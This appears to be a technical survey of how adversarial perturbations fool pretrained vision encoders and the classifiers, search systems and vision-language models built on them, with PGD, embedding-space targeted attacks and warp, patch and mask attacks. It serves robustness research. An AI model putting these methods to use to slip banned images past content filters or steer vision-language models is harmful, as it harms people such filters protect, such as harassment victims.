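# Robustness of pretrained vision encoders across types of adversarial perturbation, and how to choose a model when the threat is unknown

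## Pretrained encoders, adversarial perturbations and unknown threats

A pretrained vision encoder is a neural network, already trained on a large image collection, that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding or feature vector. Other people use the embedding instead of the raw pixels to build classifiers, image search, content filters and chatbots that answer questions about pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, meant to make such a system get the image wrong. Researchers know how to harden networks against particular kinds of change, chiefly small adjustments to pixel values, but defenders usually have to choose an encoder before they know which kind an attacker will use.

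### What an encoder is and how people reuse it

The system $f(x) = h(g(x))$ consists of an encoder $g$ and a head $h$, the small part that turns an embedding into an answer. In a classifier, the head is often one linear layer followed by a softmax, a function that converts scores into probabilities. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of 40 pretrained networks, compares two ways of fitting such a system to a new task. Linear probing freezes $g$ and trains only $h$, which has few weights. Full fine-tuning trains both, which takes more computation and changes the encoder from the one its developers released.

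An image encoder trained alongside a text encoder can perform zero-shot classification, which requires no further training. The user writes each class as a short phrase ("a photo of a dog"), and the system picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. An encoder can also supply the visual input of a vision-language model. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. The language model receives the image only as the encoder's output, so it has no other source to check that output against.

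Suppose a social media platform trains a linear head on a frozen public encoder to detect a certain kind of abusive image. Another company uses the same frozen encoder for product search, and a third uses it in a chatbot. An attacker who can push an image's embedding far from where it belongs may be able to fool all three systems without having seen any of their heads. Gupta and Passerone report evidence of this from Zhao and colleagues, who used public CLIP models to craft images whose embeddings matched a chosen target. When they gave these images to other large vision-language models, they often got the responses they wanted, with the help of queries to those models.

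### How developers pretrain encoders

The oldest method uses labels. Annotators assign each image a class, commonly one of the thousand in ImageNet-1k, and training adjusts the network until a head on top of it predicts the class. The embedding keeps whatever helps separate those classes.

OpenAI's CLIP learns by matching images to text. Training moves the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Google's SigLIP also learns by matching images to text, but it scores each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, so the loss for one pair doesn't depend on the other captions in the batch.

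Meta's DINO models learn by self-distillation, without labels or captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same image, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's.

MoCo, from Meta, and SimCLR, from Google, use contrastive learning, which brings together the embeddings of two altered versions of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. SimCLR takes the different images from the same batch, so it needs large batches, while MoCo keeps a queue of embeddings from earlier batches.

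Masked autoencoders (MAE), also from Meta, learn from images with most of their patches hidden. The encoder is trained with a decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels, and the decoder is discarded after training.

Developers also combine these recipes. Some of the encoders in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* were trained with CLIP and then with ImageNet labels. In their ordinary form, none of the objectives penalises large changes in the embedding caused by small adversarial perturbations. Contrastive learning and self-distillation do reward stability under random crops and colour shifts, but random changes are a weak test because an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

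### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Most experiments use a narrower definition. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a set $S(x)$ of allowed altered versions, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ in $S(x)$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, so $f(x') \neq y$. Researchers typically choose $S(x)$ so that every image in it has the same true label as $x$ (*RobustBench*; Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The perturbation type determines the shape of $S(x)$, and the budget $\varepsilon$ determines its size.

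The allowed set is one part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker wants a banned picture to be labelled harmless and gains nothing from the opposite error. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, whereas in a black-box attack they can at most submit images and see the outputs. A filter on a public encoder falls in between, since the attacker can know everything about $g$ and nothing about $h$. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on a secret design.

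Much of the literature limits the attacker to changes that a person can barely see, but the filter's attackers don't have that limit. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop the picture, enlarge the background or re-film a television screen to get past an automatic matching system. Their viewers tolerate the changes. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a victim needs only that the victim stays recognisable, so neither attacker gains anything from making the changes invisible.

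A robustness figure means little without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or objectives. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack from outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, because its designers never claimed it would stop such an attack. This is a fair rule for judging papers, but it does not help a platform whose filter has failed.

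### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the field. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model with weights $\theta$ gives a worse answer on image $x$ with label $y$. The update is

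$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

For a perturbation that may move each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation), the procedure goes as follows.

1. Start from the original image or, better, from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss.
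3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. It gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss. Keep only the sign.
4. Move every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
5. Project: bring any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. This is the operator $\Pi_{S(x)}$ in the formula.
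6. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses ten steps of a variant that adapts its step size, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 must then stay between 116 and 124. The same search works for other types of perturbation if it adjusts, for example, the parameters of a warp or of simulated snow instead of the pixels.

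An attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is generally intractable. An attack gives only an upper bound, so a badly tuned one makes a model look safer than it is. Mądry and colleagues offered some reassurance about PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better within the same allowed set. The conjecture is unproven, but a good deal of testing supports it.

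Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed image with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch and takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks.

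If the inner loss is low for every image in $S(x)$, no allowed perturbation fools the model, but a perturbation outside $S(x)$ still might. Whoever trains the model has to specify $S$ beforehand.

### The unknown-threat problem

To state the problem without a single fixed $S$, let each adversary $A$ have its own allowed set $S_A(x)$. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a distribution $\mathcal{A}$ of adversaries:

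$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\; A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x' \in S_A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big].$$

For a randomly drawn image and adversary, the model scores 1 only if it is right on everything that adversary may produce from the image. The defender may not use the adversaries in $\mathcal{A}$ during training.

The alternative is to let the attacker choose. For a set $K$ of adversaries, the worst-case accuracy is

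$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{A \in K}\;\min_{x' \in S_A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big].$$

This measure counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly against every adversary in the set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) state the same quantity as an error rate in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and consider it the more natural measure for security.

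Average and worst-case accuracy can favour different models. In an invented example with four possible kinds of attack, the filter keeps 80% accuracy against three of them and 4% against the fourth with encoder P, and 45% against each with encoder Q. P has the higher average, 61% to 45%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all four attacks, is at most 4% for P and at most 45% for Q. If different attacks succeed against Q on different images, its worst-case accuracy could be far lower than 45%, even zero, and the four separate accuracy figures would not reveal it.

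Real models show the same disagreement between average and worst-case rankings. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 hardened CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They scored each model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy a reference network reaches when trained on that attack. The highest average score was 67.76%, while the highest worst-case score, a model's score on its single worst attack, was 3.30%. No model was in the top three by both measures. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the models improved against every attack except elastic ones, which warp the image. These were small networks rather than large pretrained encoders, so the figures should not carry over. The reason for the split is general, though, because gains on many attacks can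 raise a model's average even when its accuracy on one attack collapses.

The best measure for the content filter depends on how uploaders attack it. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, lean towards the worst case for security, since an attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it. If one uploader discovers that a slight warp defeats the filter and publishes the method, the filter's record against other methods stops mattering. If most uploaders instead reuse old methods, an average weighted by how often each is used better reflects how many banned pictures get through. But nobody knows those frequencies in advance, and equal weights are only a convention. The worst case becomes almost useless for ranking models when one overwhelming attack in $K$ drives all their scores towards zero. The 3.30 in *MultiRobustBench* is close to that point.

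Attackers also adapt to defenses. Kaufmann and colleagues cite online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The 2024 position paper represents this with a set of known attacks that only grows. Adding an attack to the set can lower the worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, while the average may rise or fall. Attackers can also combine changes, such as cropping an image and then adding noise, and the result may lie outside every set that the defender tested separately.

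Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender gains a large advantage when the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then collect the attacker's images and train on them. A platform can easily retrain its head this way. Replacing the encoder is harder because every head that depends on it must also be retrained, so the defender in effect has to choose the encoder before the attacker moves.

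### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transfer" to mean three different things, sometimes within one paper. One is transfer of learning, described earlier, in which features from one large training run are reused for a new task. An encoder can be excellent at this and still be easy to attack.

An attack transfers when a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. The filter's opponents could train their own head on the same public encoder, attack that copy, and upload the result. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, two classifiers with nearly zero error must share some adversarial perturbations. So using a different encoder from the attacker's does not necessarily protect the filter, even if the two encoders were trained independently.

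Robustness transfers when resistance gained against one type of perturbation also holds against another. Defending against an unknown threat requires transfer, because the defender cannot train on the actual attack, but transfer is unreliable. In some experiments in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), making a model more robust to one type made it weaker against others. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a simple artificial task with two classes, no classifier does better on average over $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations than one that always gives the same answer.

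## What each type of perturbation may change

Some perturbation types limit how much pixel values may change. Others let the attacker warp the image, recolour it, cover part of it or add simulated snow. Two types can be described as "small changes" and still allow very different images.

### Small changes to pixel values

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Scale them to lie between 0 and 1, and write the attacker's change as $\delta = x' - x$. The three most common budgets each limit a different measure of its size:

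$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The allowed set contains every valid image whose change has size at most $\varepsilon$.

If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, the best attack would differ under each of the three budgets. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker would change every value by the full $\varepsilon$, because the limit applies to each value separately. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best change would be proportional to the gradient, so it would be largest where the model is most sensitive. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker would change only the few most sensitive values, each as far as the pixel range allows.

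Real networks are not linear, so attackers take many small steps, but the resulting perturbations still partly follow this pattern. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation tends to look like faint grain over the whole picture, if it is visible at all, while an $\ell_1$ perturbation can be a scatter of strongly altered pixels.

Projected gradient descent works well for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, but the projection step is awkward for $\ell_1$. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm for $\ell_1$ instead. At each step, the attacker approximates the loss as linear, finds the allowed image that is best under this approximation, and moves the current image part of the way towards it. The new image is a weighted average of two allowed images, which is always allowed, so it doesn't need to be projected.

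*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested classifiers at this resolution with budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 75 for $\ell_1$. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses the same three budgets and calls them standard choices, although they allow very different sets of perturbations.

The $\ell_\infty$ budget allows every value in an image to change by 4/255, about 0.0157. If every value changes by this amount, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.0157 \approx 6.1$, three times the $\ell_2$ budget, and an $\ell_1$ length of $150{,}528 \times 0.0157 \approx 2{,}361$, more than thirty times the $\ell_1$ budget.

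Turning a black pixel white changes each of its three values by 1, which adds 3 to the perturbation's $\ell_1$ length. An $\ell_1$ budget of 75 therefore allows 25 such pixels out of 50,176. The $\ell_\infty$ budget allows none, because each value changes by about 64 times the limit. The table gives these cases and three others.

| Change to the image | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_1$ size | Allowed by |
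|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,700 values move by 4/255 | 4/255 | 1.1 | 74 | all three budgets |
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 | $\ell_\infty$ only |
| 2,500 values move by 10/255 | 10/255 | 1.96 | 98 | $\ell_2$ only |
| 25 pixels go from black to white | 1 | 8.7 | 75 | $\ell_1$ only |
| A sharp black-and-white edge, running from top to bottom, shifts by one pixel | 1 | 25.9 | 672 | none |

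At these budgets, the sets overlap, but each allows images that the other two forbid. An $\ell_2$ budget of 8.7 would contain both of the other sets, since no change within $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 or $\ell_1$ 75 has an $\ell_2$ norm above 8.7. The largest $\ell_2$ budget in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* is 18.8 on the scale used here, which the paper gives as 4,800 because it counts pixel values from 0 to 255. A claim that $\ell_2$ robustness does or doesn't carry over to $\ell_\infty$ therefore means little without both budgets and the scale.

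Singh and colleagues point out that an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a fixed budget becomes stronger as resolution rises. At 448 × 448 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 12.2, twice the length at 224 × 224.

### Warps

A warp moves parts of the picture and leaves their colours roughly unchanged. Pixel budgets describe such movement poorly, as the last row of the table shows. Nobody would notice an edge shifted by one pixel, yet the shift far exceeds all three budgets.

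The simplest warps are rotations and translations of the whole image. They have only a few parameters (an angle and two offsets), so an attacker can try many combinations and keep the worst. Elastic warps have far more freedom. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* writes the attacked image as

$$x' = \mathrm{Flow}(x, V),$$

where $V$ assigns a small arrow to every pixel. The new value at position $(i,j)$ is the old value at $(i,j) + V(i,j)$. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones.

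If the arrows could point anywhere, neighbouring pixels might come from unrelated places and the picture would turn into speckle. To prevent this, the program takes a rough field $W$ chosen by the attacker and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel 25 pixels wide. In the resulting field $V$, neighbouring arrows are nearly the same. The budget limits the components of $W$, and the paper tests limits from a quarter of a pixel to 16 pixels. The picture looks almost untouched with a small budget and as if seen through uneven glass with a large one.

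Searching for an effective elastic perturbation is harder than searching for an effective pixel change. The paper used 100 steps for Elastic and 50 for the pixel attacks, but still expresses uncertainty about whether this fully solved the problem. Accuracy measured under elastic attack is therefore more likely than most to overstate the model's robustness.

### The ImageNet-UA construction

Kaufmann and colleagues generalised this approach in ImageNet-UA, their benchmark for attacks that a defender has not trained against. Each attack is a differentiable function $A$ that takes the original image and a list of latent variables $\delta$, the hidden settings of the distortion:

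$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad S_{A,\varepsilon}(x) = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The norm is $\ell_\infty$ for some attacks and $\ell_2$ for others, but it now measures the settings rather than the pixels. The attacker looks for the allowed $\delta$ that maximises $L(\theta, A(x,\delta), y)$. (The paper prints a minimum over the loss on the true label, which would help the model, so this is presumably a slip.)

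The search is still projected gradient descent, but its steps change $\delta$ instead of the pixels. Because $A$ is differentiable, the chain rule turns the gradient with respect to the pixels into one with respect to $\delta$. An attacker who knows the encoder but not the head can search the same set with a different objective, such as moving the embedding as far as possible.

In the JPEG attack, the latent variables are frequency coefficients. JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns, and each coefficient is the strength of one pattern. The attacker may change each coefficient by a limited amount, and the program then converts the coefficients back to pixels. Changing one coefficient alters a whole block, so the result resembles the blotches in a heavily compressed photograph.

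The Wood perturbation lays a pattern of concentric rings over the picture. The rings are produced by a sine function of distance from a centre, whose inputs are the latent variables. The attacker can bend the rings and change their spacing but cannot create an arbitrary pattern.

Snow starts from an array with only a few non-zero entries. A filter spreads each of these into a flake, and the attacker adjusts the entries to control the brightness of individual flakes. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues also let the attacker choose the direction of the snowfall.

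Elastic uses the warp described above. Its latent variables are the arrows, two numbers per pixel, or 100,352 in all.

These four and four others make up the benchmark's core set. The budgets below are the medium ones, which Kaufmann and colleagues use for their main results.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Medium budget | How the picture looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | frequency coefficients of small blocks | 3/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | blotchy, as if heavily compressed |
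| Wood | inputs to a formula for rings | 0.05 ($\ell_\infty$) | overlaid with wood grain |
| Snow | brightness of each flake | 15 ($\ell_2$) | seen through falling snow |
| Elastic | a smoothed field of arrows | 0.25 ($\ell_2$) | slightly bent |
| Glitch | shifts of each colour channel within horizontal bars | 0.05 ($\ell_\infty$) | greyed, with coloured fringes |
| Kaleidoscope | colours of overlaid polygons and brightness of their borders | 0.1 ($\ell_\infty$) | covered in coloured shapes |
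| Pixel | how strongly the program averages each block | 5 ($\ell_2$) | coarse in places |
| Gabor | a sparse array that generates striped noise | 0.04 ($\ell_\infty$) | partly hidden by stripes |

Budgets from different rows are not comparable. Snow's budget measures the brightness of the flakes, so a budget of 15 for Snow is not five times as severe as a budget of 3 for an attack whose budget measures something else.

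A pixel budget lets the attacker produce any image close enough to the original. Snow allows only images that look like the original with the attack's snowflakes on it, however large the budget, though the pixels under a flake may change a great deal.

Some of these sets may not contain the original image. Wood draws rings even when the attacker has adjusted nothing, and Kaleidoscope places polygons at random before the search begins. For these two attacks, the budget limits only how far the attacker may adjust a distortion that is already there. Elastic, by contrast, returns the image unchanged when every displacement is zero.

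Kaufmann and colleagues add eleven attacks, which they suggest for tuning defences and for more thorough testing. Klotski cuts the image into blocks and slides them. Whirlpool twists it in several places. Fog, Blur and FBM (a layered noise pattern) obscure it, and Polkadot covers it with coloured circles. Edge changes only the pixels along outlines, while Texture whitens everything except the outlines. HSV, Prison and Mix are described below.

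### Colour shifts

A colour shift changes the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of a picture but leaves the shapes where they are. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied one random setting to the whole of each image. Hue could shift up to halfway around the colour wheel in either direction, so any hue could become any other. Saturation and contrast could range from 0.1 to 1.9 times their original levels, and brightness from 0.3 to 1.7 times.

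These changes are plainly visible and far exceed typical pixel budgets. But each has only one parameter, so the attacker has very little room to exploit the details of a particular model.

The HSV attack in ImageNet-UA gives the attacker much more freedom than a uniform colour shift does. It converts the picture to hue, saturation and value, optimises a separate small change at each pixel, and smooths the result with a Gaussian filter. Its medium budget is only 0.03. The two kinds of shift have little in common beyond the colour space, so a model that handles a uniform change of tint may still fail when an attacker chooses the tint pixel by pixel.

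### Patches, written words and geometric masks

A patch attack replaces part of the picture and leaves the rest alone. If $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and $p$ is the patch's content, then

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker optimises $p$, and sometimes its position. The budget is an area. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image, and its 7,500 values may take any level from 0 to 1.

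Patches suit physical attacks because an attacker can print one and stick it on an object. The earlier ImageNet-UA paper mentions such attacks on stop signs, and others that use altered spectacle frames to fool face recognition. The closest attack in ImageNet-UA itself is Prison, which places grey bars across the picture and changes only the pixels inside them.

Written words also cover part of the picture, but the attacker relies on their meaning. The attacker may add text to the original image and choose its wording, size, colour and position. They can do this without gradients, by writing the name of the wrong class on paper and photographing it beside the object. Encoders trained on captions have a particular reason to be vulnerable. Captions sometimes repeat words that appear in the picture, so training can reward an encoder for reading them, and zero-shot classification then compares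 the image with class names. The content filter cannot treat all text as suspicious, because harmless pictures on social media often carry captions too.

Geometric masks are semi-transparent patterns of shapes laid over the whole picture. Zimmerli and colleagues took the idea from the pictures that hCaptcha uses to tell people from programs. At each covered pixel, the new value is a mixture,

$$x' = (1 - a)\,x + a\,c,$$

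where $c$ is the mask's colour and $a$ is its opacity divided by 255. They used one family with a fixed circular pattern at opacities from 50 to 140, so the mask contributed between about 20% and 55% of each covered pixel. In a second family, a code describes the pattern. For example, 6-7-2 means hexagons, seven to a row and column, each drawn as two concentric outlines.

This attacker chooses a mask from a short list of patterns and needs no access to the model, only a way to learn which pattern works. There is no limit on how much a pixel's value may change. A mask at opacity 128 can change a value by up to half the full range, about 32 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget.

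Zimmerli and colleagues also changed the background. They used a detection model to cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, checked the cut-outs by hand and pasted them onto black or noisy backgrounds. They dropped objects that filled less than 1% or more than 60% of the picture, which left 2,055 images. The object's pixels stay the same, so an encoder that fails this test was probably relying on the original background.

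### One perturbation for every image

In all the optimised attacks so far, the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\big].$$

The maximum is now taken outside the average, so the attacker must choose one perturbation for all images, which is harder than choosing one for each. For the same model and budget, the best universal perturbation cannot lower accuracy more than the best perturbations for individual images, because an attacker who can perturb each image separately could always use the universal one. Under a small $\ell_\infty$ budget, the universal perturbation is a faint texture that looks the same on every image.

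An overlay is convenient because one skilled person could compute it against the public encoder and publish it as a file, and uploaders who know nothing about neural networks could then add it to any picture. A geometric mask with fixed settings can be shared and reused in the same way, but nobody has fitted its pixels to a model.

### Common corruptions and the effect of optimisation

Common corruptions are image damage that occurs without an attacker, such as sensor noise, blur, bad weather and lossy compression. The usual collection is ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues used 19 corruption types from it, each at five levels of severity, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used eleven. Any random details, such as where the specks of noise fall, do not depend on the model. A test on corruptions therefore measures average accuracy on corrupted images, whereas an attack searches for the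 worst case.

ImageNet-C includes snow, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion as corruptions, and ImageNet-UA has an optimised attack with the same name as each. Optimised attacks reduce accuracy far more than random versions do. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network with about 76% accuracy on clean images, against their eight core attacks. Its average accuracy was 55.2% with random settings for the latent variables and 1.6% after optimisation.

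The attacks differ in how much they reduce accuracy without optimisation. Random Snow had essentially no effect, leaving accuracy at 74.8%, but optimised Snow reduced it to 0.1%. JPEG was similar, with 74.3% accuracy under the random version and 0.0% under the optimised one. Random Kaleidoscope reduced accuracy to 6.3%, which fits the observation that its polygons are there from the start.

Size could explain part of the gap, because random settings don't necessarily use the whole budget, but it can't explain all of it. In the earlier version of the benchmark, optimisation made the snowflakes fainter, and this lighter snow fooled the model more effectively than heavy random snowfall. More random tries don't close the gap either. In a separate comparison, a randomised search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

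Optimising the perturbation can also reverse which of two models does better. A ResNet-50 that Kaufmann and colleagues had trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations scored 43.2% on the random versions, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary one, but 13.9% on the optimised versions, compared with 1.6%. Someone who tested the content filter only with random snow and random compression would have picked the ordinary model, which is easier to attack.

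### Whether a person still sees the same object

An attack is a valid test of a model only if the image keeps its true label, as a person would judge it. The earlier ImageNet-UA paper makes this requirement part of its definition. Pixel budgets in the usual range are small enough to meet it, but someone has to check visible distortions. The risk is clearest with the Mix attack, which blends the image with one from another class. With enough blending, the second class becomes the correct label.

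A perceptual budget limits an estimate of how different two images look to a person, usually the distance between their features inside a trained network. This allows many kinds of change at once, but because the estimate comes from a neural network, an attacker may find images where it is wrong.

Kaufmann and colleagues paid raters to label images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet by multiple choice, taking the majority answer of four people for each image. Raters could also mark an image as too corrupted, but were asked to do so only when necessary. They labelled 95.4% of clean images and about 91% of attacked ones correctly. Their accuracy was between 90% and 93.4% for seven of the eight core attacks, but 80.2% for Glitch, where they marked 16% of images as corrupted or ambiguous. So perhaps a fifth of a model's errors on Glitch would be hard to count as failures of the model, while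 the other attacks mostly left the correct class recognizable. This check supports the medium perturbation budgets but doesn't cover the high ones.

Zimmerli and colleagues ran a smaller test on the 6-7-2 mask, which was among the most damaging to the models. Six people each sorted 25 pictures per opacity into ten easily distinguished classes, with no time limit. They got everything right without the mask. With it, their accuracy was 97.3% at opacity 64, 96.0% at 96 and 93.3% at 128. An ordinary ResNet-50 choosing among the same ten classes scored 26.2% at opacity 128. The decline from 97.3% to 93.3% is a difference of only six answers, but the gap between people and the ResNet-50 is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

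Telling ten distinct classes apart is an easy test, however. Someone who can tell a church from a fish through a lattice of hexagons might not be able to tell two breeds of terrier apart, which the full ImageNet task often requires. The six participants also saw only one pattern, so their answers don't show that the circular mask at opacity 140 leaves every object recognisable. Neither paper includes a human test of colour shifts, where the correct label can depend on colour itself. Orange and lemon are both ImageNet classes, and a large enough hue shift makes one look much more like the other.

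## Attacks on the encoder without knowledge of the task

The projected gradient descent attack described earlier raises the loss of a finished classifier, so the attacker needs the head as well as the encoder. Someone trying to get past the content filter has only the public encoder $g$, but that is usually enough, because they can compute the gradient of the embedding with respect to every pixel.

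Attackers differ in what else they know. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an insider, who has both the encoder and its training images, from an outsider, who has only the encoder and must compute perturbations on unrelated images. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder the victim uses has to compute perturbations on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that they also work on the victim's encoder.

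### Two objectives in embedding space

Let $D$ be a measure of distance between embeddings. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from where it started, and a targeted attack pulls it towards the embedding of some other image $x_t$:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} D\big(g(x'),\, g(x)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{x' \in S(x)} D\big(g(x'),\, g(x_t)\big).$$

The search is the same as before, with $D$ in place of the classifier's loss. In the untargeted version, the search can't start from $x' = x$ if $D$ is a squared distance, because the distance is at its minimum of zero there and so the gradient is zero too. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) avoids this by first adding random noise that is far too faint to matter in itself.

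A large displacement of the embedding doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. A linear head gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot g(x) + b_k$, where $g(x)$ is the embedding. If the attack moves the embedding by $d$, the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $k$ changes by $(w_y - w_k)\cdot d$, which is zero when $d$ is at right angles to $w_y - w_k$. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't choose $d$ to reduce this lead, and relies on a large displacement having some component that does. Against a two-class abuse filter, the attack could even raise the picture's score for abuse.

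The targeted version avoids this problem. The uploader picks a harmless photograph that the platform already accepts, say of a beach, and alters the banned picture to move its embedding towards the photograph's. If the two embeddings coincide, every head gives both pictures the same output, whatever its weights. With CLIP, the target can also be a sentence. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) move image embeddings towards the text embedding of a description the attacker writes.

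The choice of $D$ strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings, which suits CLIP because CLIP matches images to text by direction. For other encoders, *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) first subtracts the average embedding of a set of training images, because some encoders place all their embeddings far from the origin and the angles between them then mean little. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares distances for a targeted attack on six small encoders. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded almost every time with Euclidean distance, while its success rate with cosine distance ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the encoder. A linear head responds to an embedding's length as well as its direction, so matching the direction alone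 can leave the prediction unchanged.

### What the attacker loses by not knowing the task

Pulfer and colleagues call an attack on the final task's loss task-specific and an attack on the embedding task-agnostic. To compare them, they define the relative efficiency of the task-agnostic attack as

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{\text{perf(task-agnostic)} - \text{perf(no attack)}}{\text{perf(task-specific)} - \text{perf(no attack)}},$$

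where perf is the system's performance on the task. Suppose accuracy is 90% on clean images, 10% under the task-specific attack and 20% under the task-agnostic one. Then $\eta$ is 87.5%.

Attacks on classification seem to lose little effectiveness when the attacker doesn't know the task. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked three vision transformers with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, half the usual budget. Projected gradient descent with access to the labels succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of images, while moving the embedding without labels succeeded on 96.5% to 98.1%.

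An attack on the encoder's embedding produces a perturbation that works on more than one system. Pulfer and colleagues found that task-specific perturbations are strongest on the task they were computed for and transfer poorly to other tasks. In one of their examples, a perturbation aimed at a classifier leaves another head on the same encoder largely unaffected, while an attack on the embedding misleads both. If an uploader got past the filter by attacking its loss, product search might therefore still recognise the picture.

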